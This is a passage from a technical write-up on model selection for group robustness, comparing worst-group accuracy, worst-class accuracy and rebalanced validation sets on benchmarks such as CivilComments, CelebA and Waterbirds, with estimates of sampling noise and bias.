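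The effective sample size gives a rough idea of the cost. It is the number of equally weighted examples that would give an average with the same variance:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

For half of the MultiNLI validation set, equal group weights reduce the effective sample size from about 41,200 to 5,600. On CivilComments with four groups, it is about 9,000 with class balancing and 8,700 with group balancing. Group balancing therefore reduces the effective sample size only slightly more than class balancing does on CivilComments, but class balancing also leaves little imbalance for it to correct.

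The best class weights depend on the amount of data as well. *Thumb on the Scale* derives the weight on the rare class that equalizes the two classes' error rates, assuming a squared-error loss and normally distributed features. If $\pi$ is the rare class's share and $\delta$ is the number of features divided by the number of retraining examples, the weight is

$$\rho = \frac{1-\pi}{\pi} + \left(\frac{1-\pi}{\pi} - 1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi - \delta}$$

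The first term is the ordinary class ratio, and the second grows as data become scarce. With 768 features and 22,590 comments, the formula gives a weight of 9.2 for CivilComments, compared with a class ratio of 7.9. With fewer than about 3,400 comments, $\delta$ would exceed $2\pi$, and no weight could equalize the errors.

The real correction is probably much smaller, because most features carry little information. In the paper's image experiments, two or three directions accounted for 99% of the variance in the features. If the same were true of BERT's features, the correction for CivilComments would be less than 0.01, and the ordinary class ratio would be close to the best weight.

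## How does the selection set change which model wins?

The selection set is the held-out data on which researchers compare trained models before choosing one. If they choose by average accuracy on CivilComments, they tend to pick a model that misses many toxic comments. Choosing by accuracy on the worse of the two classes needs no group labels, and it led LaBonte and colleagues to the same model as choosing by worst-group accuracy (WGA).

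### Group labels used only for selection

Researchers often describe a debiasing method as needing no group labels when they mean only that the training set needs none. Idrissi and colleagues point out that every method they tested, including ERM, still requires a validation set with group labels to choose the hyperparameters and the stopping epoch. Jo and colleagues compare seven debiasing methods that train without group labels, and all seven use them on the validation set. In CivilComments, the validation set is about a sixth the size of the training set, but it still requires identity labels for 45,180 comments.

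*Spread Spurious Attribute* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2022) argues that researchers who have spurious-attribute labels for validation examples should train on them as well as use them for tuning. Its method, SSA, uses the labelled examples to train a model that predicts the spurious attribute, then runs group DRO on the predicted groups. On CelebA, SSA had a WGA of 89.8%, compared with 81.1% for Just Train Twice (JTT), which uses the same labels only for tuning. On the sixteen groups of CivilComments, SSA scored 69.9% and JTT 69.3%, a difference well within the noise. One would expect training on the identity labels to help this little if class imbalance is the larger problem on CivilComments.

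### Selection by average accuracy

Idrissi and colleagues measured how much WGA falls when they choose models by average validation accuracy, which needs no group labels. The table gives test WGA averaged over CivilComments, CelebA, Waterbirds and MultiNLI:

| Method | Selected by WGA | Selected by average accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 80.5 | 65.6 | 14.9 |
| Group subsetting | 78.8 | 68.4 | 10.4 |
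| Group-balanced sampling | 78.4 | 61.2 | 17.2 |
| Class-balanced sampling | 76.2 | 63.1 | 13.1 |
| JTT | 74.1 | 54.4 | 19.7 |
| ERM | 73.5 | 57.9 | 15.6 |
| Class subsetting | 69.6 | 45.2 | 24.4 |

The ranking of the methods also changes. Group subsetting replaces group DRO as the best method, class-balanced sampling overtakes group-balanced sampling, and JTT falls behind ERM. ERM selected by WGA also beats every method selected by average accuracy, including those that use group labels for the whole training set. In these experiments, group labels helped more in the small validation set than in the large training set. Idrissi and colleagues do not report the losses in accuracy for each dataset, so the loss on CivilComments may differ from the average.

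The class ratio explains why average accuracy is a poor guide on CivilComments. The validation set has 40,125 non-toxic comments and 5,055 toxic ones. If $A_N$ and $A_T$ are a model's accuracies on the two classes, its average accuracy is

$$0.888\,A_N + 0.112\,A_T$$

A one-point gain on non-toxic comments therefore offsets a loss of almost eight points on toxic ones. In the retraining experiments described earlier, ERM's average accuracy is almost five points higher than that of class-balanced retraining, but its WGA is about 17 points lower.

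Selecting by average accuracy can also lead to the wrong stopping point. As the effect of upsampling fades during long training, a network should flag fewer comments, which raises its average accuracy and lowers its WGA. This would explain why group subsetting, which stays stable in long training, lost the least, but not why class subsetting lost the most.

### Worst-class accuracy and the bias-unsupervised score

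Worst-class accuracy is the lower of a model's accuracies on the two classes:

$$\text{WCA}(f) = \min_{y \in \mathcal{Y}} \; \frac{1}{n_y} \sum_{i:\, y_i = y} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) = y_i]$$

Here $n_y$ is the number of examples in class $y$. Yang and colleagues note that WGA reduces to worst-class accuracy when the attribute is unknown, because each class is then a single group. They compared 20 algorithms on 12 datasets and found that worst-class accuracy was surprisingly effective for choosing models without group labels. They classify CivilComments, CelebA and Waterbirds as having class imbalance, the problem that worst-class accuracy detects best.

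In 2023, Tsirigotis and colleagues proposed the bias-unsupervised validation score as a way to recover the groups without group labels. The score replaces the spurious attribute with the predictions of a deliberately biased model, then measures accuracy on the groups formed by the true class and these predictions. On CivilComments, these groups may have little to do with identity. The first model in JTT labelled almost everything non-toxic, and if the biased model did the same, the groups would nearly coincide with the classes.

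LaBonte and colleagues chose between class-balancing methods using worst-class accuracy, the bias-unsupervised score, and worst-group accuracy (WGA) itself. On CivilComments, all three led to mixture balancing with a 3:1 ratio, which has a WGA of 77.6%. On CelebA, all three led to subsetting. On Waterbirds, selecting by worst-class accuracy or WGA led to a 2:1 mixture, with a WGA of 81.1%, while selecting by the bias-unsupervised score led to upsampling, with 79.9%.

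This was an easy test because LaBonte and colleagues chose only the balancing technique and the mixture ratio, and kept the learning rate and the number of epochs fixed. Idrissi and colleagues searched more broadly, over many hyperparameters and stopping points, which leaves far more room to pick a bad model when using a substitute score.

### When worst-class accuracy should fail

Worst-class accuracy should fail when a small group does much worse than the rest of its class. Suppose the weaker group makes up a share $s$ of its class and its accuracy is $d$ points below that of the other group. The accuracy on the class is then

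$$A_{\text{class}} = A_{\text{weaker}} + (1 - s)\,d$$

so it overstates the weaker group's accuracy by $(1-s)d$. Toxic comments that mention an identity make up 58% of the toxic validation comments. If they are the weaker group, the class accuracy hides 42% of the gap. Blond men make up only 6% of the blond people in CelebA's validation set, so the class accuracy hides 94% of the gap there.

The proportions of the groups within a class can reverse the choice between two models. Suppose that in one class, model A is 50% accurate on the weaker group and 90% on the other group, while model B is 80% and 86% accurate, and that both models do better on the other class. With CelebA's proportions, worst-class accuracy is 87.6% for A and 85.6% for B, so selecting by worst-class accuracy picks A, even though its worst-group accuracy is 30 points lower. With CivilComments' proportions, worst-class accuracy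 is 66.7% for A and 82.5% for B, so the same criterion picks B.

The agreement on CelebA in LaBonte and colleagues' test is therefore somewhat surprising. The collapse of upsampling and upweighting may have lowered accuracy on blond women as well as blond men, which would have made it visible in the class accuracy.

The same problem should arise on CivilComments when researchers score the identities separately. Only 162 of the 5,055 toxic validation comments mention one of the "other religions". If a model's accuracy on those 162 comments fell by 50 points, its accuracy on the toxic class would fall by only 1.6 points. LaBonte and colleagues tested the four-group version, so their result does not show that worst-class accuracy is a good substitute for worst-group accuracy with sixteen groups.

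### How noisy is worst-group accuracy?

Group labels remove this problem, but the accuracy on a small group is noisy. If a model's true accuracy on a group is $p$ and the selection set has $n$ examples from that group, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The table gives the standard error for the smallest group in half of the validation set, the part that DFR leaves for selection, assuming a true accuracy of 80%:

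| Benchmark | Examples in the smallest group | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| CivilComments, four groups | 1,055 | 1.2 |
| CivilComments, sixteen groups | 81 | 4.4 |
| MultiNLI | 306 | 2.3 |
| CelebA | 91 | 4.2 |
| Waterbirds | 66 | 4.9 |

Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise because both models classify the same examples. If two equally accurate models differ in correctness on 10% of a group's $n$ examples, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{0.1/n}$, or 1.0 point for four-group CivilComments and 3.3 points for CelebA. Training several networks with the same settings, as Idrissi and colleagues did, averages out the randomness of training but does not reduce the sampling error, because all the networks share one selection set.

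Measured WGA is also biased downwards, even though the measured accuracy of each group is not, because the group with the lowest measured accuracy tends to be one whose examples happened to be unusually hard. If sixteen groups had the same true accuracy and standard error, and their errors were independent, the lowest measured accuracy would on average be about 1.8 standard errors too low.

The real groups differ in size. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80% on all eight toxic groups and higher on the non-toxic ones. Its worst-group accuracy (WGA) measured on half of the validation set would average about 76%, roughly 4 points below the true value. Overlap between groups should make this bias slightly smaller, because a comment that mentions two identities affects both groups in the same way. With four groups, the same calculation gives a bias of only 0.6 points.

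This bias affects selection because it varies between models, and it is largest for those with similar accuracy on every group. Suppose a second model is 78% accurate on toxic comments that mention men and 90% accurate on every other group. Because one group is clearly the worst, the model's measured WGA averages about 78%. It would usually be selected over the more even model, although its true WGA is two points lower.

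Choosing the best of many models creates a bias in the other direction. The winner was probably lucky on the selection set, so its validation score overstates its true accuracy. A separate test set avoids this. In one setting, Yang and colleagues deliberately select models by worst-group accuracy on the test set itself to find each algorithm's best possible performance, so the scores from that setting are optimistic.

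Test scores on four-group CivilComments are fairly precise because even the smallest test group has 6,455 comments, which gives a standard error of 0.5 points at 80% accuracy. CelebA's test set has only 180 blond men, which gives a standard error of 3.0 points at the same accuracy.

### Selection with two examples per group

In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) compared five ways of correcting biased image classifiers when group labels exist but the smallest groups are tiny. Most of their datasets had 800 training and 200 validation images, with only two of the validation images from each minority group. For four of the five methods, they selected models by average group accuracy, the unweighted mean of the accuracies on the four groups.

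If a group has two images, its measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and a single image changes the average group accuracy by 12.5 points. If one model is truly 80% accurate on such a group and another is 60% accurate, and their errors are independent, the worse model ties with or beats the better one 54% of the time. Validation scores could also be far from test scores. Before any correction, a classifier for cancer in tissue images had an average group accuracy of 75.0% in validation and 55.3% in testing.

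Delzer and Bender call selection under these conditions "inherently unreliable". Their main evidence is that some methods did better with error-prone, automatically inferred group labels than with true ones. On a synthetic dataset of coloured squares, for instance, Group DRO had an average group accuracy of 64.2% with inferred labels and 61.3% with true labels. Noisy selection is a plausible explanation, but they did not test it by repeating the experiment with a larger validation set. The explanation also fits one of their examples poorly, because a similar reversal occurred on a medical dataset whose validation set they had not reduced in this way.

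The method that did best most often, counterfactual knowledge distillation, did not use group labels for selection. It edits images until the classifier changes its prediction, and a teacher judges whether the true class has changed too. The selection score is the share of edits that pass this check. The validation set therefore needs no minority examples, but the teacher must be reliable. Delzer and Bender used a model trained on balanced data as the teacher, which gave the method information that the others lacked.

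A small selection set can still be enough to choose a good model. Nam and colleagues report results for JTT with only 5% of the usual validation set. On Waterbirds, where the smallest groups then have about seven images, WGA fell from 86.7% to 76.0%. On CelebA, with about nine blond men, WGA was 82.2%, compared with 81.1% for the full set. If the candidate models differ greatly, even a rough estimate of WGA can be enough to identify a good one.

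Four-group CivilComments is far from this extreme. A random selection set would have to be as small as about 43 comments for its smallest group to have only two examples. With sixteen groups, a set of about 560 comments would be small enough, so a team that could label only 1,000 would have around four toxic comments about "other religions".

### Rebalancing the selection set and scoring each group

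Researchers can make selection less dependent on the large groups by rebalancing the selection set or by reporting accuracy for each group. Rebalancing changes each group's weight in average accuracy, and therefore what the average estimates. Accuracy on a single group does not depend on the sizes of the other groups, so changing the group sizes affects only its variance.

| Selection score | Effect of equalizing the classes | Effect of equalizing the groups |
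|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | Changes the estimate | Changes the estimate |
| Worst-class accuracy | Changes only the variance | Changes the estimate |
| Accuracy on each group | Changes only the variance | Changes only the variance |

Worst-class accuracy changes when the groups become equal in size because each class's accuracy is an average over groups. WGA is a partial exception to the last row. Each group's accuracy keeps the same expected value, but the minimum is biased downward, and more noise increases that bias.

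The worked example based on Bayes' rule shows how the choice of score decides the winner among its three classifiers. Their scores, in per cent, are:

| Selection score | Unbalanced | Class-balanced | Group-balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, original proportions | 92.5 | 84.6 | 84.1 |
| Average accuracy, equal classes | 74.2 | 84.6 | 84.1 |
| Worst-class accuracy | 50.6 | 84.6 | 84.1 |
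| Average accuracy, equal groups | 73.4 | 83.6 | 84.1 |
| WGA | 41.0 | 78.4 | 84.1 |

Equalizing the classes in the selection set, which requires no group labels, is enough to rule out the unbalanced classifier. Only the two scores that use group labels rank the group-balanced classifier first. Choosing the class-balanced classifier instead lowers worst-group accuracy by 5.7 points, compared with 43 points for the unbalanced one.

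Waterbirds shows the same effect with real models. Landbirds on water make up 39% of the images in its evenly split validation set, but 4% in the training set. Average validation accuracy is therefore a much better guide to WGA than it would be at the training proportions. When Jo and colleagues selected their method's settings by average accuracy on this set, WGA was 89.3%, compared with 90.9% when they used group labels. For the 89.3% result, they also built the method's reference set without group labels, so selection accounts for at most part of the difference.

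Discarding comments to equalize group sizes makes the measured accuracies noisier, so it is better to keep every comment and reweight the average. Measuring a rare group's accuracy more precisely requires collecting more comments from that group. Adding 1,000 toxic comments about "other religions" to half of the validation set would reduce the standard error of that group's accuracy from 4.4 points to 1.2.
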